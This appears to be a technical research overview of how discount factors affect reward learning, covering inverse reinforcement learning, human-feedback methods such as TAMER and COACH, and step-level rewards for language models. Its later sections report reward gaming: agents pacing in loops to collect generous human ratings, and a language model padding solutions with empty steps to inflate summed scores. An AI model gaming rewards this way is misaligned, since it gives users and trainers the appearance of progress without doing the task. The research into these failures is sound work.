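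Adding the same constant to every estimate makes no difference, so h can be useful even when it is far too low. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states, where a small reward lies nearby on the left and the better route, to the right, starts with a penalty. At γ = 0.9, the best policy always goes right. Halving the discount factor without an estimate makes the policy short-sighted, but using the values of moving at random as the estimate restores the best policy. Moving at random earns little, but its values rise and fall along the chain in much the same way as the true values. Using the short-sighted policy's own values as the estimate doesn't help, because they reflect the same mistake.

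The researchers also tested the method on simulated robots, using estimates learned from the results of earlier policies. It sped up learning on most tasks, although the gain was minor on one and the method may have settled on a worse solution on another. Lowering the discount factor without an estimate did not improve on the same algorithm at its usual discount factor, so the benefit came from combining the shorter horizon with the estimate. For a hopping robot, λ = 0.95 worked best, and performance dropped when λ rose above 0.98.

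An agent can often play well by always choosing the action that would earn the most on average if all its later actions were random. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, analysed 155 benchmark tasks without chance events, most of them video games, and found that this rule was optimal in 104. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 tasks but in only 15 of the other 51. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) reports that the same rule approximately solves more than half of the tasks when chance is added.

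These agents need to plan only one step ahead, but they still need information about the distant future. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the value of random play by adding up all undiscounted rewards until the end of the episode, up to 200 steps later.

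## What goes wrong when a reward is learned under the wrong discount factor?

A learner with the right rewards can often do well even if its discount factor is too low. A wrong discount factor can do more lasting damage earlier, when developers infer the rewards from people's behavior. The learned reward may then omit a delayed benefit that a short-sighted person wanted. In the worst case, it is almost unrelated to the person's preferences.

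### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a record of someone's choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published use, in which researchers estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

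Choices reveal preferences only if one assumes something about how the person chooses. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three standard models:

- **Optimality.** The person always takes the best action.
- **Boltzmann rationality.** The person makes mistakes, but an action's probability rises exponentially with its value.
- **Maximal causal entropy.** The person maximises the return plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied.

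Each model includes a discount factor, which the developers usually have to supply.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with γ = 0.7 chooses between the reassurance, worth 1 now, and the repayment plan, worth 3 after five steps. The plan's present value is only 0.50, so they pick the reassurance 62 per cent of the time. An algorithm that is given the value of the reassurance but assumes γ = 0.9 has to find a later reward x for which x × 0.9⁵ = 0.50. It infers 0.85 instead of 3 because it attributes the effect of the person's impatience to a lower reward for getting out of debt. A policy trained on the inferred reward would choose the reassurance at every discount factor, even γ = 1, because 0.85 is less than 1.

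If the algorithm assumes too high a γ, its estimate of a delayed reward is too low, equal to the true reward multiplied by (true γ / assumed γ)^delay. For example, if the person's γ is 0.90 and the algorithm assumes 0.91, it undervalues a reward five steps away by 5 per cent and one 100 steps away by 67 per cent.

This error does no harm if developers only want to imitate the person in the same situation. At γ = 0.9, a policy optimized for the inferred reward chooses the reassurance, as the person usually did. The error causes problems when the situation changes. If a quicker plan delivered the same benefit after one step, the person would value it at 2.1 and usually choose it. The policy would value it at 0.77 and still choose the reassurance, so it would be more short-sighted than the person it learned from.

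An impatient person who wants to be free of debt and a patient person who hardly cares about debt can make the same choices, so more records of those choices wouldn't help developers tell them apart. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward and how they choose from behaviour alone. Developers therefore have to assume a model of how people choose or learn one from other data.

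### Potential shaping at two discount factors

Even an algorithm that assumes the correct discount factor can't identify the reward uniquely. One reason is potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ to each state and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Entering a state earns an extra γΦ, and leaving it one step later costs Φ, which discounting reduces to γΦ. The two cancel. All that remains over a whole course of events is −Φ(starting state), which is the same for every policy.

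Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that even perfect knowledge of a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour does not determine this shaping, or how an action's reward is divided among the states it might lead to for a given average. Neither ambiguity matters while the discount factor and the environment stay the same, because, as Skalse and Abate show, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ only in these two ways and by a positive scale factor.

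The cancellation fails if the person chooses with one discount factor, γ₁, and developers use the reward with another, γ₂. Φ(s₁), the potential of the second state, enters the sum as +γ₁Φ(s₁) on arrival and as −γ₂Φ(s₁) on departure. The same happens at every later state, so the shaping terms add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) × [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

The second part depends on which states the policy visits, so it can change the ranking of policies. It can also be arbitrarily large, because nothing limits the size of Φ.

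An example with two states, "in debt" and "solvent", shows the effect. Someone in debt can spend, which earns 1 point and leaves them in debt, or repay, which earns nothing at that step and 2 points at every later step. At γ = 0.90, spending for ever is worth 10 points and repaying is worth 18. Now set Φ to 0 for being in debt and vary it for being solvent:

| Φ(solvent) | Reward for repaying | Reward per step once solvent | Value of repaying at γ = 0.90 | Value of repaying at γ = 0.91 |
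|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 20.2 |
| 100 | 90 | −8 | 18 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 900 | −98 | 18 | −90.9 |
| −1,000 | −900 | 102 | 18 | 131.3 |

The four rows describe people with very different preferences. The person in the third row loves making the payment and hates being solvent, while the person in the fourth is the opposite. But all four would behave identically if they discounted at 0.90, so no amount of data on their behaviour in this environment could distinguish them.

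Suppose developers assume γ = 0.91. Spending forever is then worth 11.1 points, so repaying is better in the first and last rows and worse in the other two. Reducing the error in γ to 0.001 wouldn't remove the problem, because a Φ about ten times as large would have the same effect.

### How far off can the reward be?

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error using a distance between rewards that reflects how they rank policies. Skalse and Abate remove from each reward everything that doesn't affect the ranking, scale what is left to the same length, and take half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't.

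Skalse and Abate's Theorem 4 covers models of choice in which potential shaping doesn't affect behaviour, including all three standard ones. If the assumed discount factor differs from the person's at all, no algorithm based on such a model can guarantee a distance below 0.5. They call rewards this far apart nearly orthogonal, meaning that one is almost no guide to the other. The theorem holds in any environment where actions can affect the next state, and for any discount factor that developers use to judge the result.

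The proof uses two rewards that are pure shaping terms, one the negative of the other. At the person's discount factor neither affects behaviour, but at a different one they rank policies in opposite orders and are a distance of 1 apart. The algorithm receives the same behaviour in both cases, so it returns the same reward, which must be at least 0.5 from one of them. Unless the returned reward ranks all policies equally, that distance is at least 0.71, the distance between two rewards at right angles. If developers instead judge the result at the person's own discount factor, the ambiguity is in which reward the algorithm returns, because shaping at the assumed factor doesn't change how well a reward fits the behaviour.

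Some mistakes about the person are less serious than a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate note that a Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any error about how often the person makes mistakes, because this only rescales the reward. But they prove a similar negative result, Theorem 5, for errors about where actions lead. In one example, an agent moves on a grid where a step to the right may slide diagonally. Two rewards can both favour moving right on this grid, yet one favours right and the other left when the agent moves exactly as intended. An algorithm that wrongly assumes people foresee the consequences of their choices therefore has the same problem as one that assumes the wrong discount factor.

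### Why the worst case may be avoidable

Theorem 4 rules out a worst-case guarantee. A single pair of badly matched rewards is enough to violate that guarantee, even if the algorithm does well on nearly all others. The standard is so strict that the usual noisy models of choice fail it after an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour, as another of Skalse and Abate's theorems shows. Theorem 4 is therefore weak evidence that a slightly wrong γ would ruin a typical application.

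Restricting the possible rewards can remove the extreme cases. Suppose the developers in the debt example know that every reward lies between −5 and 5. The magnitude of Φ(solvent) is then at most about 5.6, which changes the value of repaying at γ = 0.91 by at most 0.6 points, so repaying remains clearly better than spending. Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions may help, but point out that the true reward has to satisfy them too.

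*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more recent positive result that also restricts the rewards, describing them with a limited set of parameters. It assumes that some reward near the expert's true one explains the expert's behaviour. The error then stays bounded, and the learned reward leads to about the same performance as the expert's in new environments. The result isn't about discounting, and a wrong discount factor could easily break its assumption. In the repayment plan example, the reward that explained the person's behaviour was 0.85, while the true one was 3.

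That example also shows that restricting the rewards limits the ambiguity but doesn't correct the systematic undervaluation of delayed goods. The algorithm had only one number to estimate, so shaping played no part, and it still got the wrong answer.

### Do ratings and comparisons have the same problem?

Whether shaping matters for ratings and comparisons depends on what the evaluator judges. Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of feedback would leave undetermined even with unlimited data. Apart from rewards for steps that can never occur, the results are:

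| Feedback | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole episodes | Shaping, with Φ = 0 at the start |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping, with the same Φ at every possible start |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of every length, including single steps | Nothing |

Comparisons of whole episodes thus leave almost as much freedom in the choice of reward as behaviour does. In every row of the debt example, a rater with γ = 0.90 values repaying at 18 points and spending for ever at 10. If developers fit a per-step reward to such comparisons and then train the policy at 0.91, the same leftover term appears. Skalse and Abate state Theorem 4 only for behaviour, but the algebra of shaping is the same for comparisons.

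Comparisons of single steps remove this freedom because a single step involves no discounting. However, the result requires the raters' errors to follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, since it infers the size of each reward difference from how often raters disagree. It also assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it, but the subjects in Knox and colleagues' delivery game also considered where the van was when the clip ended.

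Ordinary chatbot training avoids the shaping problem differently. The reward model gives each response one score without dividing it into rewards for later steps, so developers don't have to assume a discount factor for the rater. But the undervaluation remains, because a reward model fitted to a rater with γ = 0.7 scores the repayment plan half a point below the reassurance. Developers who read the scores as a measure of benefit to the user would make the same mistake as the algorithm that inferred 0.85.

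### People who discount hyperbolically

A fixed γ is probably the wrong kind of model for people, because hyperbolic discounting fits their choices better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 at the next step, and the benefits give +30 at the step after that. The person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

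Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 point, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. What the person does depends on how they deal with this change of mind:

- A **resolute** person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises.
- A **naïve** person doesn't foresee the change, buys the membership and then goes home.
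- A **sophisticated** person foresees it and never buys the membership.

All three have the same reward and the same discounting, so an algorithm also has to account for which kind of person it is observing. If it assumed a fixed γ, it would have to treat the naïve person's purchase as a mistake or infer that they enjoy buying memberships.

Knowing the person's type and exact discounting still isn't enough. Skalse and Abate prove that, for noisy versions of all three types, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies at a fixed γ. This holds in nearly every environment whose episodes all end within a set number of steps, unless γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away. If the person's discounting matches γ at one step but differs later, the problem remains in some environments.

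A developer who wants to help a hyperbolic discounter act on their long-term interests therefore can't infer those interests from their behaviour, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of how they choose. Like Theorem 4, this result puts no restrictions on the reward, so prior knowledge about what people value could narrow the possibilities. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when an algorithm assumes the wrong discount function.

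### When a known bias helps

Short-sighted behaviour can reveal more about someone's preferences than rational behaviour does, if the algorithm models the short-sightedness correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward. In one task, a driver merges into traffic, and the algorithm has to work out which of four rewards the driver has. In every case it knows how many steps ahead the driver plans:

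| Steps the driver looks ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of a second method's estimate to the true reward (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

With four possible rewards, identifying the right one 25 per cent of the time is no better than guessing. Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whichever reward they had, so their behaviour didn't show which reward it was. Among drivers who looked three or five steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged.

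The benefit disappears if the algorithm ignores the bias. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could give worse results than keeping the initial guess about the reward. In one small grid world, a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is farther away than that. An algorithm that assumes the person can see both rewards infers that the nearby one is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

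An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. In many cases, an algorithm that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even an algorithm that confused two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a fixed limit on the number of steps, did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

Under Theorem 4, even a tiny error in γ can be disastrous. Chan and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this because their algorithm chose from a short list of modest rewards, with none of the enormous shaping terms behind the theorem, and because they measured average performance instead of the worst case. In the random tasks, for example, the list had 64 candidates, each assigning one of four values to each of three states.

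This finding would be harder to use with real people, who have several biases at once. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one only if its model of the bias is precise. They suggest asking people to act short-sightedly on purpose when they demonstrate a task, so that the bias is known in advance, but they haven't tested this.

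## Can a far-sighted learner make up for a short-sighted evaluator?

A far-sighted learner can make up for a short-sighted evaluator, but only if later scores measure the consequences that earlier scores left out. Suppose a short-sighted chess teacher marks each move by the pieces it captures. A learner that adds up the marks over a whole game can still discover that giving up a pawn now wins a queen later. If nobody scores the later consequence, adding up the marks doesn't help. And if the teacher already gave the sacrifice a high mark because of the queen it would win, adding the later mark counts the queen twice.

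### What a rating can mean

In the earlier debt example, spending earns 1 point now, while repaying earns 2 points at every later step. A trainer who watches an agent make this choice, and who discounts at γ = 0.90, could score it in three ways:

| What the score measures | Spend | Repay |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Total value, if the agent chooses well afterwards | 17.2 | 18 |
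| Improvement over always spending | 0 | 8 |

Researchers define an action's advantage as its total value minus the total value of carrying on as usual.

A learner that receives immediate rewards has to look ahead, since at γ = 0 it would keep spending. If it instead receives total values or advantages, it can use γ = 0 and take the action with the highest score, because the trainer has already included the later points.

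Trainers don't say which kind of score they are giving, and *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) lists interpreting their feedback correctly among the main challenges of learning from it. An algorithm that misinterprets the scores can learn badly. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues gave simulated feedback to several algorithms in a ten-by-ten grid. When the feedback consisted of immediate rewards, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up discounted future rewards, learned well, while TAMER, which considers only the next rating, did badly.

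### TAMER and COACH

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) describe their system TAMER, which learns from a person who watches an agent and presses keys to reward or punish it. People react a fraction of a second late, so TAMER spreads each key press over the agent's last few actions. It then fits a model that predicts the person's rating of any action in any state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

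The learner ignores later ratings (γ = 0), so the trainer alone has to account for each action's later consequences when rewarding it. The model learns which actions the trainer likes but not the goal they serve.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats ratings as advantages. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues designed it after an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017). In the first two runs, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third run, every dog took the same passable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step of that route 9.8 on average if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if passably and −10.8 if well.

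People therefore praised or criticised the same step depending on what the dog usually did, as they would if they were rating advantage. But the ratings match advantage only roughly, because a dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of about zero, and those dogs got the lowest average rating of all. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) reports two similar animal-training experiments, in which people's feedback looked more like comments on actions than like rewards for the learner to maximise.

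COACH makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism, in proportion to the rating. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed to learn the two that combined earlier lessons. In a separate test, praise made TAMER unlearn a behaviour. Many quick rewards had taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball. One weaker reward for staying still then lowered the predicted rating of that action below the rating for moving forward, so the robot moved forward.

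Real trainers' ratings don't average zero, so the learner's discount factor can matter. It would hardly matter if ratings were exact advantages. An agent's later advantages average zero as long as it keeps behaving as it does now, so adding them changes nothing on average. Shah and colleagues use the zero average in one of their proofs.

### The positive-circuits problem

People praise learners much more than they criticise them. Knox and Stone found that, of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive a car up a hill, 45 had given more reward than punishment in total. Eight of the Tetris trainers did so even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

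This generosity is harmless at γ = 0 but can ruin a far-sighted learner. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a goal and −0.5 for each step away, and the episode ends at the goal. An agent that is one step from the goal can finish, for a total of 1. It can also step back and forward again for ever, for a total of

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

| γ | Value of finishing | Value of pacing |
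|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

Pacing is worth more than finishing once γ exceeds about 0.82. The trainer has rated every step sensibly, and a TAMER agent with the same ratings would walk straight to the goal. Knox and Stone, who first described the problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call a loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit. A bigger reward for finishing could outweigh the loop, but it would have to exceed 24.6 at γ = 0.99, and at γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough.

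Positive circuits may explain why researchers who trained agents on human reward discounted future reward so heavily, a pattern nobody had pointed out before. Programmers who write a reward function themselves rarely set γ below 0.9, but researchers using human reward had set it to 0.7 in an online chat room, 0.75 in a simulated kitchen and 0 in TAMER. A system for a prosthetic arm used γ = 0.99 but took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13 per cent of its value. Knox and Stone had to write to other researchers to find out three of the values.

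### Tests at different discount factors

To test the explanation, Knox and Stone first took 19 reward models fitted to people's ratings of TAMER agents in the car task, where a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They then trained a learner on each model's predicted reward, using 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 of its 4,000 attempts with any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. But with every model, the car collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the learner was succeeding at its own objective even though it failed at the trainer's goal of reaching the top.

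These trainers had taught an agent with γ = 0, so they had no chance to adapt to a far-sighted one. In the next study, people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each person trained a robot with one of five discount factors until it reached the water five times or took 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 people remained.

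The robots used VI-TAMER, a far-sighted version of TAMER. It fits the same model of the person's ratings, but it also knows where each action leads. About 40 times per step, it goes through all the cells and sets the value of each to

the highest available (predicted rating + γ × value of the next cell)

The robots did worse as γ rose. Knox and Stone's significance tests imply that all ten robots reached the water five times at γ = 0, compared with seven of eight at γ = 0.7, five of ten at γ = 0.9 and one of seven at γ = 1. Within each group, any robots that never found the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than the robots that did.

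Some trainers did adapt. One trainer, whose robot had γ = 0.9, said the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. At γ = 0.99 and above, most trainers gave more punishment than reward. Even so, 35 of the 42 fitted reward models contained at least one positive circuit.

Making every rating negative would stop the pacing, because the robot would gain by ending the episode quickly. Knox and Stone reject this fix because it assumes that every ending is good. A car that loses points until its trip ends may do best by crashing, since a crash also ends the trip.

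### Where the far-sighted learner succeeded

A better fix is to keep the task going after the agent reaches the goal. In the continuing version of the maze, a robot that reaches the water returns to the start and keeps collecting ratings. With the same change to the pacing example, an agent that always moves towards the goal would earn +1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with 24.6 for pacing.

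With this change, 14 of 20 robots reached the water all five times at γ = 0.9, as did 19 of 23 at γ = 0.99 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. Setting γ to 1 rarely suits tasks without an end. For values below 1, success no longer depended on γ. Knox and Stone describe the result at γ = 0.99 as the first successful far-sighted learning from live human reward.

Knox and Stone also tested whether the successful robots could find another way to the water when their usual route was blocked just before it. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 did so within 100 steps, but only one of 14 trained at γ = 0.9 and none trained at lower values did. When the robots started from each of ten cells that were off the best route, 18 of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99 reached the water every time. Knox and Stone acknowledge that these robots may have had more experience of those cells during training. Still, the results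 suggest that a far-sighted learner can work out what a trainer wants in situations the trainer never rated.

Ending the episode can also make a theoretically supported method fail. Shah and colleagues argue that a far-sighted learner will find the trainer's intended policy if each correct action scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0. They sum these scores over an episode that never ends. If the episode instead ends at the goal, the learner gets a higher discounted return from pacing back and forth than from finishing whenever γ exceeds about 0.62.

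### Where it failed

VI-TAMER can update every cell only because the maze is tiny. In larger tasks, most algorithms concentrate on states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone anticipated this problem in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* and tried a version that plans up to 40 steps ahead from the robot's current position. In the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, this version first reached the water after an average of 272 steps, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER.

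Their explanation is again that generous ratings raise the values of familiar cells, while cells that the robot has never reached or planned through keep their starting value of zero. The robot therefore stays in familiar cells and never gets the ratings that would lead it to the water. In the car task, too, removing the ending helped, but performance still fell as γ rose above 0.7.

In a further study, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the water. VI-TAMER did best in the continuing version. But in the version where the episode ended at the pit or the water, the local planner did better than VI-TAMER, probably because the local planner was worse at finding positive circuits. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for practical applications and far-sighted learning as a goal for research.

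### Mistaking advantage for reward

Reward models fitted to comparisons raise the same question about what the feedback means. Knox and colleagues found in the delivery game that regret fits people's choices between clips better than partial return does. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when developers assume partial return anyway. The regret of a single step is the negative of its advantage over the best policy, so the "reward" model learns an advantage, which the training algorithm adds up as if it were reward.

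If the model learns the advantage exactly, this does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage, so no sequence of actions can total more than zero. A policy that always takes the best action gets that total at every γ. This is a special case of potential shaping in which the best policy stays the best when the discount factor changes, unlike the shaping in the debt example. It can also speed up learning, because each score immediately shows whether the action was right.

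In practice the model only approximates the advantage, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine its overall level, because adding the same constant to every step's score leaves every comparison unchanged. For example, the vehicle that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal has an advantage of 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. If the fitted scores are all 1.5 too high, these become 1.5 and −0.5. Stepping towards the goal and back again then gains 1 point, and at γ = 1 the vehicle never arrives. This positive circuit comes from fitting the model and can arise even if the raters weren't generous. If the scores are too low, the policy instead learns to end the episode, even in tasks where it would do better to continue.

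In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with simulated preferences, Knox and colleagues compared adding up the learned scores with taking the best-scored action. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the total score of the best loop predicted which method did better. Including clips that continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward, moved the scores closer to the right level but didn't fully correct them. So the mistake is often harmless, at least in small worlds, but it can introduce an arbitrary bias for or against finishing an episode.

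*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids the mistake by training the policy directly on regret-based preferences, without a separate reward for the algorithm to add up.

### What follows for language models

Chatbot training treats each reply as a complete task, so the discount factor between turns is effectively 0. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems gave no reason for this. If the raters' scores are immediate rewards, training ignores the rest of the conversation, but if they are advantages, choosing the highest-scored reply is correct because the raters have already judged how it affects what follows.

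That defence depends on how well raters foresee consequences. A rater who wrongly expects the reassurance about a debt to work out well will see nothing to regret in it, and interpreting the score as an advantage doesn't correct the rater's mistaken prediction.

Developers could instead raise γ between turns. Suppose the repayment plan brings a benefit of 3 points five turns later in the same conversation, which makes it worth 1.77 at γ = 0.9. How much credit the plan receives depends on what the evaluator scores:

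| What the evaluator does | Credit at γ = 0 | Credit at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 0 for the plan and 3 when the benefit arrives | 0 | 1.77 |
| Gives 0 for the plan and never scores the benefit | 0 | 0 |
| Foresees the benefit and gives 1.77 for the plan | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Gives 1.77 for the plan and 3 when the benefit arrives | 1.77 | 3.54 |

Raising the discount factor γ fixes only the first case. The second is likely to be common, because most delayed effects of a chatbot's advice arrive after the conversation ends. If the evaluator scores the benefit twice, the plan beats a rival answer that is immediately worth 2.5 points, even though the rival is better.

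Programming comes close to the first case, because tests can score each attempt immediately. In *Kevin* (2025), a language model learned to write fast programs for graphics processors and improve them over several turns. When each attempt was credited only with its own score, a poor early attempt got no credit for leading to a fast program later. Adding the discounted scores of later attempts corrected this, and a discount factor of γ = 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns. The model trained this way made worse first attempts than models trained under other settings, but it improved more afterwards.

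A higher γ also helps when the main reward depends on the final result. *ProCredit* (2026) reports that raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased agents' task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. At γ = 0.95, the first turn receives 63 per cent of the final reward in a ten-turn attempt and 23 per cent in a 30-turn attempt. Discounting therefore favours short attempts even at tasks that need long ones, and most of the drop in completion at the lower γ was on medium and hard tasks. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) suggests using the same effect to keep responses short.

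Ratings of chatbot replies may have more in common with the key presses of Knox and Stone's trainers. Suppose a reply that solves the user's problem scores 1 and ends the conversation. Another reply leaves part of the problem unsolved, scores 0.8, and brings the user back for a second reply that also scores 0.8. If the learner adds up scores across turns, the incomplete reply leads to a higher total whenever γ exceeds 0.25. This prediction comes from the maze studies and is not a finding about chatbots, although rewards for single reasoning steps can cause similar loops. In principle, the remedy from the maze would work here too. If the learner's total continued into the next user's conversation, solving problems at once would earn 1 point per turn, while dragging them out would earn only 0.8.

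## Why do step-by-step rewards draw policies towards local credit?

When an evaluator scores each step of a policy's work, the policy can drift towards local credit, meaning points it can earn without finishing the task. This usually happens because the learner adds up scores that don't make sense as a sum, much as the learner in the chess example could count the same queen twice.

Developers score steps because a single score at the end doesn't show which step went wrong, and gives the policy nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Tev* that a policy that solves a task 5 per cent of the time will fail every attempt in 66 per cent of its batches of eight.

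### What a step score can estimate

A step score can estimate whether the step is correct, the chance that the attempt will succeed from that point, or how much the step changed that chance. In the terms of the previous section, the chance of success is a total value and the change is an advantage.

Suppose a policy solves a certain problem half the time, and one of its attempts reaches the right answer in five correct steps. Step 2 only copies a formula from the question.

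| Step | Correct? | Chance of success after it | Change in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Total | 5 | 3.9 | +0.5 |

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the training objective for step rewards as a plain sum over the steps. That works for the last column but not for the other two, as two more attempts at the same problem show:

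| Attempt | Sum of correctness | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five steps above | 5 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
| The same, but restating step 3 three times | 8 | 6.3 | +0.5 |
| Step 1, nine restatements of it, then a wrong answer | 10 | 6.0 | −0.5 |

Every score in the table is accurate, but summing the correctness scores ranks the failed attempt first, and summing the chances ranks it well above the clean solution. Each restatement is a correct step that leaves the attempt in a promising position, so the attempt keeps earning points for progress it made in step 1.

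The changes avoid this because they telescope, meaning that the terms in the middle cancel. If p₀ is the chance at the start and p₅ the chance after step 5, then

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p₅ − p₄) = p₅ − p₀

Once the answer is known, the final chance is 1 or 0, so the total is the outcome minus the starting chance. The starting chance is the same for every attempt at the problem, so ranking attempts by this total gives the same order as ranking them by outcome, however many steps they take.

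This is potential shaping with the chance of success as the potential, so the terms cancel only if the learner uses the matching discount factor, here γ = 1, and the estimates are right at the end. *TACO* (2026), a training method for agents that use tools, rewards changes in its measure at γ = 1 but doesn't treat the argument as a guarantee, partly because the measure only approximates the chance of success.

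### Paying for empty steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw a language model learn to pad its solutions. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward that combined a process reward model's scores with a reward for the right final answer. To label the process reward model's training data, they had another model continue each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. The scores therefore reflected the chance of success more than whether the reasoning was valid.

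| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer + summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answer + step scores with "Clip" | 30.3% |
| Final answer + step scores with "Delta" | 30.7% |
| Final answer + step scores with both | 31.4% |

With summed step scores, accuracy dropped to 11.2 per cent after the first of five passes through the data, then fell further. Solutions grew longer and broke up into tiny steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One solution began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later included steps such as "nothing", which scored 0.13. Its total was 146 points, while a correct answer was worth 5. The process reward model rightly gave the emptiest steps low scores, but adding any step that scored above zero still raised the total.

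Subtracting a fixed amount from each step's score doesn't solve this, because steps that score above that amount still add to the total reward. When Gao and colleagues tested this on artificial solutions, repetition could still receive more reward than the correct solution. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a step can lower the total reward but never raise it.

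Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, whereas rewarding the change in the chance of success would mean subtracting the previous step's score. Under Delta, the scores of later steps cancel, so each step's credit is its own score plus the reward for the final answer. This is the same as using γ = 0 for the step scores and γ = 1 for the answer. Both methods stopped the damage, but the step scores then added at most 0.9 points to what rewarding the final answer alone achieved.

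*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies often try to "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps. Its reward deducts 0.3 points from a solution that loops and never reaches the right answer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus given only once per milestone can't be accumulated by repeating steps, though it can still change which attempts the policy prefers.

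### Thinking without solving

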